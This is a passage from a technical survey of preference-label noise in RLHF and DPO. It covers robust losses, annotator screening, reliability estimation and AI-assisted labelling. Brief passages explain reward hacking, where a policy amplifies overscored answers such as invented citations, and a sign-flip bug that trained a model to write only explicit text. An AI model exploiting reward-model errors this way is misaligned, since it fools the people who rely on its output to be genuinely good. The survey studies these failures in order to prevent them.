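| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, an imitation of the true reward worked better than the true reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, partly because the comparison included the compressed reward. A measure combining variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

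Errors can still do harm. With enough training, policies trained on an imitation of the true reward stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall. This was especially likely with reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best choice varied by policy. The least accurate reward model produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not in the true reward.

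Random label flips can therefore slow training even if they leave every ranking unchanged. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two answers. If flips shrink the gap between the answers' scores from 2.20 to 1.05, the reward variance falls by more than three quarters. Rescaling the scores can offset this drop, but flips also shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, and rescaling can't undo that.

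In a smaller study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Surprisingly, policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did best on all three. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting when the most accurate reward models were used. In the relevance task, the most successful reward model also gave more varied scores, which fits the theory of Razin and colleagues, but in the factuality task the most successful one gave less varied scores.

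The study is weak evidence for preferring less accurate reward models. The other reward models used to evaluate the results were only 70% to 78% accurate. The researchers varied accuracy by changing the amount of training, not the quality of the labels, so the study doesn't show that noisy labels are useful.

Average accuracy can also hide rare errors that training amplifies. Suppose one answer in 1,000 from the reference model contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores such answers one point above all others. Random test pairs would rarely include one, so the error would lower measured accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But the best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of an invented citation by about 22,000, so 96% of the policy's answers would contain one.

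Real training usually stops well before it reaches that solution, which limits the damage. But stronger optimisation makes any overscored kind of answer more common. This is called reward hacking, and it can result from a bias that annotators share or from too few labels on unusual answers.

### Losses that allow for noise

Most preference pairs have only one label, so the model is never trained on the average that the flip formula describes. Let z be the gap in favour of the recorded answer, which in DPO is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. The ordinary loss, −log sigmoid(z), keeps falling as z grows, so a model trained on a mislabelled pair enough times can memorise the error.

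Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log sigmoid(z) − ε log sigmoid(−z)

With ε at 0.2, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a gap of 1.39, and training narrows any wider gap. Wang and colleagues used the reward-model version of this loss, called label smoothing, in their 2024 study of HH-RLHF. Label smoothing discourages memorising but doesn't recover the original preference. On average, it has the same effect as flipping another 20% of labels. If flipped labels have already reduced a true 90% preference to 74%, smoothing reduces it further to 64%.

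Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects the average instead. If ε equals the flip rate, the following loss has the same average over flipped labels as the ordinary loss has over correct ones:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log sigmoid(z) + ε log sigmoid(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label a weight of −0.33. At 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2, so each mistake has a much larger effect. The correction removes the distortion on average, but the larger weights add random variation, so the developer still needs more data.

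Both losses require a value for the noise rate, ε, and a wrong value can do harm. Suppose 74% of labels favour response A after 20% of them have flipped. If the developer sets ε to 0.2, rDPO recovers the true 90%. At 0.1 it gives only 80%. At 0.3 it gives 110%, which is impossible, and training would push the gap between A and the other response to widen without limit.

In their 2026 paper on unbiased alignment, Wang and colleagues try to make the choice less delicate. Their loss for DPO, called UDPO, predicts the label after a possible flip:

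loss = −log[(e^z + a) / (e^z + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

The same formula works for a reward model if z is the gap between its scores. When a label strongly contradicts the model, this loss levels off, so the label has little effect on training. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the model toward the recorded answer, assuming a 20% noise rate. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

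| Loss | Model strongly favours the other answer (z = −5) | Model is undecided (z = 0) | Model strongly favours the recorded answer (z = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| UDPO | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Ignoring labels that strongly contradict the model makes sense only if the model is usually right in those cases. If the model has already learned a strong preference for confident answers, UDPO will largely ignore the labels from annotators who noticed factual errors in them.

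Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO still finds the right solution if the developer overestimates the label noise. The proof assumes that one response in every pair would always win if the labels had no errors. If 60% of people sincerely prefer a secular answer about grief and the developer assumes 40% noise, UDPO treats the choice as unanimous.

The researchers compared the losses by training Llama 3.2 3B on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with some labels reversed, then using GPT-5 to judge the trained models' answers against the starting model's. They also tested IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers in each pair, and Dr.DPO, which allows for training data that may be unrepresentative.

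| Method | Win rate, no added flips | 20% added flips | 40% added flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Adding 20% random flips barely reduced performance with the better methods, while label smoothing barely helped. The team searched for the best settings for each method, so a developer with no reliable way to compare settings may do worse. The ranking of methods varied with the task. On Reddit summaries with 40% added flips, Dr.DPO won 82.9% of comparisons and UDPO won 77.2%.

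Galatolo and Beloucif compared methods on their probe's labels, whose errors are not random. Smoothing helped DPO more in their test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With a smoothing value of 0.4, the DPO model's losses to a model trained on the original labels fell from 63% to 33% of comparisons, but its wins rose only from 17% to 25%. Most of the drop in losses came from additional ties.

They also conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels well, because IPO with probe labels often matched or beat IPO with the original labels, but their other results cast doubt on this. On the Nectar and UltraFeedback datasets, DPO with probe labels beat DPO with random labels in nine of ten comparisons, but IPO with probe labels lost to IPO with random labels more often than it won, for all five models. IPO may therefore have been learning badly from any labels in this set-up.

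Other recent methods estimate how much to trust each pair. Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight the pairs, without using any labels known to be correct. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjust the weights so that the policy's preferences stay the same after the rewording. They report the clearest gains at medium and high rates of random label flips. Consistency under rewording is a weak test of accuracy, though, because a model that always prefers lists will pass it.

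In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) start from an estimated probability q that one answer is better. They then assume that the estimate is off by √(ρq(1 − q)) in whichever direction most increases the loss, where ρ sets the degree of caution. When ρ is 0.04 and the policy already favours the preferred answer, training treats a 74% preference as 65% and a 98% preference as 95%. This makes the policy less confident where people are divided.

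Kim and colleagues argue that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about human preferences. This is true when the uncertainty comes from lasting disagreement, but more data can resolve uncertainty that comes from independent errors.

### Errors that no loss can repair

A loss function uses only the recorded labels, so it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same labels. In the earlier example, the 42% of labels that favoured the accurate answer could just as well have come from sincere preferences as from a misleading tone.

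Even the rate of random flips can't be determined from the labels alone. If 74% of labels favour one response, the true preference could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, or 74% with none flipped. Wang and colleagues assume that each pair has a certain winner, which is one way to determine the rate, but this assumption counts every minority choice as an error.

Nor can any loss make up for a good answer that was missing from the candidates, even when every label is right.

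## Getting reliable labels from people

No loss function can remove an unwanted habit that all annotators share, so a developer has to catch it during labelling. OpenAI had this problem in 2019 with a summarising model that mostly copied its source text, and it rebuilt its labelling process for a follow-up project in 2020.

### The 2019 project

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working through Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers gave Scale short instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

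Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation model on 60,000 labels, after which it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers suspect that some annotators mainly checked whether sentences were copied, because this was quick.

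Scale did have quality checks. A few trusted annotators labelled many items, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these gold items into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But if the trusted annotators also favoured copied sentences, freelancers who did the same would have scored better on the gold items.

The checks also became easier for freelancers to spot as training changed the policy, because the gold items still used summaries from the original model. Labels fed into training as they arrived, so the reward model had sometimes learned from a poor annotator's labels before Scale identified the person.

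A screening test also needs many gold items. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, while an honest annotator who is right on 80% of such items fails 32% of the time. With a pass mark of 33 out of 50, these chances fall to about 2% and under 1%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that in a short project, finding good annotators can easily take more labels than training the model.

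In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug made the policy seek low scores instead of high ones. Annotators had instructions to give low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers slept. The researchers suggested letting any annotator halt training, as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line.

### What OpenAI changed

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge.

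Recruits went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

In the main work, annotators read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale. The team paid them by the hour rather than per comparison.

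Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show annotators where they differed from others. The researchers also labelled some items as an audit. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether standards were drifting, they kept including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, and annotators' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

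The team also stopped feeding labels into training as they arrived. It collected them in large batches, which left time for checks.

Agreement between annotators and researchers was much higher than in 2019. The kappas below assume that people would choose each option equally often by chance:

| People compared | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and an annotator | 38%, kappa 0.17 | 77%, kappa 0.54 |
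| Two researchers | 61%, kappa 0.48 | 73%, kappa 0.46 |

The 2019 figures are for Reddit summaries. The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement rate between researchers and annotators, but its detailed results give 38% for that rate and 46% for agreement between two annotators.

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because random choices agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. The kappas suggest that researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, while agreement between annotators and researchers rose considerably.

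This wasn't a controlled test of the new process, because the team changed the instructions, training, recruitment, choice format and timing all at once, and different models wrote the summaries. The 2020 figures also leave out comparisons where someone expressed no preference. The 77% covers summaries from only one model, and the estimate across all the training data was 73%. Part of the improvement must also come from selection, since the team kept people who agreed with it.

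After the initial screening, leaving out annotators with lower agreement did not measurably improve the reward model, and removing labels that annotators were less confident about made it worse. Once people have passed a reasonable screening test, even their weaker labels may be worth keeping.

### Three labels per pair or three times as many pairs

A developer can also reduce errors by asking several people to judge the same pair. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 38.4%.

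The same budget could instead buy one label each on three times as many pairs. With random errors, the value of a label is roughly proportional to (1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. A single label with a 20% error rate is worth 0.36 of a perfect one, so three pairs with one label each are worth 1.08, compared with 0.63 for one pair with a majority label from three.

| Accuracy of one annotator | Accuracy of a majority of three | Value of three single labels relative to one majority label |
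|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 1.4 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 2.2 |

Labelling new pairs is a better use of money than relabelling existing ones at every level of annotator accuracy, as long as new pairs cost almost nothing to produce. They are expensive if an expert has to spend an hour writing each prompt. For annotators who are right 80% of the time, repeated labelling becomes the better choice when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it. Repeats are also worth buying for a test set, where one wrong label directly distorts the result, and they are the only way to measure agreement.

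A developer can save money by collecting the third label only when the first two differ. This gives the same result as always taking a majority vote of three, but if each annotator is 80% accurate, it takes an average of 2.32 labels per pair.

In the 2020 project, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% expected if annotators and researchers were equally accurate and made errors independently. The team still usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more comparisons. Voting would have helped little in the 2019 project, because the annotators seem to have shared a preference for copied text.

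### Estimating truth and reliability together

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight annotators by reliability without knowing any correct answers. Their algorithm estimates the true labels, uses those labels to estimate each annotator's reliability, uses the reliabilities to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

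For example, Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same ten pairs. All three agree on four pairs, Cleo is outvoted on four, and Ana and Ben are each outvoted on one. If the majority is always right, Ana and Ben are 90% accurate and Cleo is 60% accurate.

The algorithm then reconsiders the pair on which Ben and Cleo outvoted Ana. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054 if the majority is right and 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036 if Ana is right. The majority's answer is now only 60% likely, which in turn lowers Cleo's estimated accuracy:

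| Stage | Ana and Ben's accuracy | Cleo's accuracy | Probability that the majority is right when Ana or Ben is outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Next round | 89% | 52% | 52% |
| Final result | 89% | 50% | 50% |

The algorithm estimates that Cleo is guessing, because Cleo sides with Ana and Ben on only four of the eight pairs where they agree, the number expected on average from coin flips. Cleo's vote therefore no longer settles the two pairs on which Ana and Ben differ. One annotator can also outvote two if that annotator is reliable enough. If an annotator with 95% accuracy disagrees with two who are 60% accurate, the lone annotator has an 89% chance of being right.

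The full algorithm estimates a table for each annotator instead of a single accuracy:

P(true label is t) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

Here π(t) is the overall share of pairs with true label t, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability that annotator 1 records y₁ when the true label is t. A table of these probabilities can capture an annotator's habits, such as declaring too many ties.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this algorithm to helpfulness judgements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The mean reliability of MultiPref's 227 annotators was 0.646. Random guessing would score about 0.33, because the labels include ties and annotators therefore have three options. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those below 0.4 had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

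The HelpSteer2 mean was 0.617, but the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as one person, and one position may combine the work of many people.

They then trained models on the estimated labels. They dropped pairs that the algorithm labelled as ties and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. In MultiPref, the algorithm labelled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging. For Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Without the reliability estimates, the Llama model scored 42.5%, so giving disputed pairs less weight didn't help by itself.

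The Dawid-Skene algorithm needs several labels on at least some pairs. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid this requirement by using the model's own preferences as evidence. If the model thinks the recorded choice is right with probability p, and the annotator's reliability is η, the label is correct with probability:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

When an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 makes a choice that the model considers 1% likely, w is only 8%, so the label has little effect on training. An annotator's reliability is the average w across their labels, and the method updates it as the model learns. With DPO and a fixed reliability η, the method is mathematically equivalent to UDPO with a noise rate of 1 − η. What it adds is learning a separate rate for each annotator from the data.

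Training Llama 3 8B on MultiPref with RE-PO instead of ordinary DPO raised its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%. Cao and colleagues didn't test a version that used the same reliability for every annotator, so the gain may come from general noise correction. Their main experiments treated each dataset as the work of a single annotator.

In a separate test with simulated annotators, RE-PO's estimates of their reliability closely tracked the true values as the researchers added random errors. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could treat the wrong labels as reliable if the starting model is badly misaligned. Like UDPO, it also tends to discount labels that correct the model's mistakes.

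### When weighting penalises a minority

Both methods assume that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe theirs as a way to summarise conflicting judgements rather than proof of one correct answer, but it still treats judgements that differ from the estimated truth as errors.

In a hypothetical dataset, 80% of pairs have a factual answer and 20% involve religious values. Each annotator is right on 90% of the factual pairs. On the religious pairs, most annotators prefer the secular answer, while a minority consistently prefer the religious one. If the algorithm takes the majority view as the truth, it rates the majority's accuracy at 92% and the minority's at 72%.

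The algorithm weights each vote by the logarithm of the annotator's estimated odds of being right. A minority annotator's vote therefore counts only 39% as much as a majority annotator's, even on the factual questions, where the two groups are equally accurate. If the developer runs the algorithm on the religious pairs alone, the minority's estimated accuracy falls toward zero, and the algorithm counts their votes for a religious answer as evidence for the secular one.

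Annotators who receive harder pairs can also look unreliable. Huang and colleagues argue that estimating the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together accounts for difficulty. This probably helps, because the algorithm's estimate of the correct label is less certain when annotators disagree on a pair. But the formula has no term for difficulty, so it still attributes some of the disagreement that difficulty causes to the annotators.

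A developer can reduce these problems by estimating annotators' reliability only on questions with checkable answers, or separately for each subject. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* cautions against using researchers' labels as the standard when people may reasonably disagree, and recommends hiring annotators from the groups the model will affect.

### Fatigue, time pressure and AI use

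An annotator who passes every test may still work badly at the end of a long day. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the effect of fatigue on this kind of feedback. Survey research suggests that fatigue matters, because people answer differently late in a long questionnaire. Some also choose the same option repeatedly without considering the question. Shuffling the items prevents the same ones from always coming last. Randomising which answer appears on the left turns a habit of clicking left into random noise instead of a consistent bias.

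Pay can also encourage haste, because annotators paid per item earn more by hurrying. The 2020 project removed that incentive by paying an hourly wage, but hourly pay does little to prevent rushing if the company also sets tight time limits.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*, a 2026 report in The Verge and New York Magazine (published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Nearly all those who worked for the data company Mercor said that demands grew, time limits shortened and pay fell as projects went on. One worker's project stopped two days after she joined, and managers cancelled it a few days later. On another project, she got 45 minutes' notice of a Sunday evening training session.

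Another worker feared dismissal for being slow, so he switched off the time-tracking software while reading instructions and worked unpaid when he exceeded the limit. This makes the task look quicker than it is, so managers who rely on the records may set the next limit too low. Workers also often don't know which company will use their data or what for, and their contracts forbid them to discuss it even with colleagues. The annotators in the 2020 project, by contrast, could ask the researchers.

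These accounts show how working conditions could cause errors, but they don't measure how many. Many of the workers also wrote prompts and rubrics, which takes longer than choosing between two answers.

Time pressure also makes it tempting to use a chatbot. A retail specialist whose job was to write prompts that a model couldn't handle told Dzieza that her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her prompts harder, and used another chatbot to make the text sound human.

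Cox reported in September 2026 that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The internal rules reportedly also prohibit AI detectors and the writing assistant Grammarly (International Business Times, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, 2026).

The dismissals don't show how common it is for annotators to use chatbots. The best-known estimate comes from Veselovsky and colleagues, who in 2023 gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Their sample was small, and chatbots have improved greatly since. The task also required writing, whereas an annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is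 better and clicks on its choice leaves no text to analyse.

This kind of cheating can also defeat the statistical checks. If two of three annotators consult the same chatbot, they will usually agree with each other and outvote the person who does the work. The Dawid-Skene algorithm would then rate those two as the most reliable.

### Checking whether users pay attention

When a chatbot's users choose between answers, the company can't easily insert gold items into their conversations or ask them to judge the same pair again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one of which is known to be stronger, and recording how often each user prefers the stronger one:

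P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + a × (μ − 1/2)

Here a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, a user who pays attention half the time chooses it 62% of the time, and someone clicking at random chooses it 50% of the time. After 50 choices, chance alone typically moves a random clicker's result by about 7 percentage points, so the method can identify extreme cases but not small differences in attentiveness.

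Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users, who made 50 choices each. These users followed a reward model when attentive and chose at random otherwise. With μ at 0.74, a model trained on all the choices beat its starting point 60% of the time. Removing the users who seemed least attentive raised this to 64%, and filtering by their true attentiveness raised it to 67%. When the same model wrote both answers, the method couldn't distinguish between users and filtering made no difference.

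Real users are harder to classify. The experiments assume that μ is the same for everyone, but a user who asks easy questions may get two good answers and have little reason to favour the stronger model. That user would look inattentive, as would someone who likes the weaker model's blunter style. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or accounting for their prompts. Even then, the method measures attention rather than judgement, and an attentive user can still prefer the more flattering answer.

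## Using AI to supply or check preference labels

An annotator who secretly consults a chatbot undermines the checks on the labels. A developer can also use a language model openly, either to label every pair, to label most pairs and leave the rest to people, or to check labels that people have already made.

| | Model labels everything | Model labels most pairs | People label, model checks |
|---|---|---|---|
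| What goes in | Prompts, pairs of answers and written criteria | The same, plus a budget for human labels | Pairs that people have labelled |
| How pairs are routed | All go to the model | Some go to people, usually where the model seems likely to be wrong | The model flags labels that conflict with its own scores |
| What comes out | An AI label for each pair | Mostly AI labels and some human ones | Human labels, with some removed or reversed |
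| Where it fails | The model's biases affect every label | People never see the model's confident mistakes | The model may remove correct but unusual labels |

### A model labels every pair

The developer gives a language model the prompt, the two answers and the criteria, and asks which answer is better. Models can favour an answer because of its position, so in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) randomised the order. They also asked several models several times and combined the results. They estimate that an AI label often costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a careful human one.

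Language models working alone matched 75% of the labels that annotators had carefully checked on objective questions, and 63% on subjective ones. People working without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. The annotators who checked the labels could consult chatbots, so the comparison may be biased towards the models.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

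effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The errors of nine language models used as judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Having fewer independent votes matters because, if judges were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority of nine would be right 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority of three.

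Dsouza and Kovatchev found a similar pattern in preference labels, where language models tended to agree with each other more than student annotators did. The models' choices correlated moderately with the students', but the two groups agreed poorly on how much better the preferred answer was. High agreement between model judges is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right.

A judge can also share biases with the policy. If both favour long lists, the judge will reward them during training, and test scores will hide the problem if the developer also uses that judge for evaluation. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, labelled data with OpenAI models but used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for evaluation, because judges tend to favour their own output. This doesn't remove biases shared by models from different companies, so the developer still needs to compare the judge's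 preferences with people's.

AI labels are easiest to defend on questions with a right answer. Liu and colleagues compared a panel of all their labelling models with their best reward model. The panel scored higher on a benchmark of checkable answers (89.6% against 87.2%) but lower on real people's preferences (75.7% against 79.8%).

### People take the pairs a model gets wrong

Reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF) looks for a model's labelling mistakes without needing the correct labels. A reward model trained on AI labels learns the main patterns in them, so a label that breaks those patterns stands out. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers cautious medical answers but chose the answer endorsing garlic. The reward model may still score the cautious answer higher.

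Xu and colleagues ran the method in rounds on a random quarter of each dataset:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on the labels. It then sorts the pairs by score gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.
3. The team finds two bends in the sorted curve. Above the upper bend, the gaps are large and most labels are right. Below the lower bend, the gaps are small or negative and many labels are wrong.
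4. If a gap is about as far below zero as the upper bend is above it, or further, the team reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from that point, covering 4% of the quarter in each round.
5. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look safe. It leaves out many doubtful AI labels at first and fewer in later rounds.

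On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 74.7% on test pairs, and human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised this to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team then had the final reward model relabel all the pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on them with DPO. The table shows how often Claude preferred each policy's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

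| Labels used | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that RLTHF matches full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the labels, and that the resulting policies can do better. Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test prompts, so chance could explain much of the two-point lead over the corrected human labels.

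More importantly, nobody labelled anything new for these experiments. The team trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, then reversed the labels that the model contradicted (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). These corrected labels served as ground truth and were used whenever RLTHF required a human label.

This makes the 6% figure optimistic. Labels that already fit one reward model are easier for another to learn. After the full relabelling, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 91.8%, far above that of Anthropic's reward model on uncorrected labels. The simulated annotators also made no errors, even on the difficult pairs that RLTHF selects for them. The correction step used every human label in the dataset, which a developer starting from nothing wouldn't have.

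On HH-RLHF, replacing GPT-4o's labels with the original human labels raised the win rate by only 1.8 points, while correcting those human labels raised it by another 4.7.

RLTHF still needed human labels. In a test that started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF was about 75% after five rounds without human labels, while the full method reached 87.7%. Adding human labels without repeating them, and keeping doubtful AI labels, gave only 75.8%.

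*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing with real people on a related task, judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of the 50 verdicts that matched the most common one. High-quality human raters had supplied the trusted answers for all 1,918 sentences.

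The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of ordinary raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right more often (71.3% against 60.5%). Using people's labels for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be slightly smaller.

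Sending only low-confidence verdicts to people can't correct the checker's confident mistakes. By these figures, about 205 sentences still had the wrong verdict, and about 125 of those were never sent to a person because the checker's confidence was too high.

### Predicting which prompts need people

In *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), the research institute Ai2 tried to predict where a human label would most improve the trained reward model. A pair that is hard for a model can be just as hard for a person, and paying for a human label then gains little.

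The Ai2 team built MultiPref for this purpose, with labels from both people and GPT-4. The team made many mixtures of the two, trained a reward model on each, and scored the models on RewardBench, a test of reward models. It then fitted a quadratic formula that predicts the RewardBench score from how many pairs of each kind people labelled, such as pairs with long prompts or similar answers. With this formula, the team can simulate many new mixtures and use the one with the highest predicted score, without training a reward model on each.

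The best mixture of human and AI labels, in which people labelled about 37% of MultiPref, beat the fully human version on RewardBench. Miranda reports similar gains on HelpSteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex requirements. This may be because models can handle the simple prompts, while the most complex ones are at least as hard for people as for models.

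The 37% figure excludes the large initial cost of collecting both human and AI labels for the same pairs, which the team needed to fit the formula. The saving comes when a developer reuses the formula on new data. The method also optimises for a single benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that when reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently rise.

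### People label and a model checks

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways to clean preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score the trained model's answers. One cleaning method asked GPT-4o to score both answers in each pair and flagged labels that conflicted with its scores. Another used six public reward models and flagged a label when more than half of them scored the rejected answer higher. The table gives the trained models' average scores, where higher is better.

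| Treatment of flagged pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o flags, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o flags, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Committee flags, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee flags, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs flagged by the committee gave the highest score on all four datasets. On HelpSteer2, removing pairs flagged by GPT-4o gave a worse result than no cleaning. Since a reward model also did the scoring, some of the committee's success may come from the two rating similar responses highly.

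Reversing labels is riskier than removing them. If 60% of the flagged labels are wrong, reversing them all leaves 40% wrong. By the earlier formula, (1 − 2η)², each pair is then worth 4% of a perfectly labelled one. Reversal also can't help when both answers are bad.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports consistent gains from removing pairs in which a reward model scored the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one. But such a filter can also remove sincere minority preferences.

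### Human and AI curation at scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines all three arrangements. Liu and colleagues, at the company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered fewer than a million pairs. Language models described each pair, including how objective and controversial the choice was, and wrote guidelines for judging it. Annotators then labelled some of the pairs under strict rules. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves.

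The team trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on human labels. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool for each pair the model got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their instructions.

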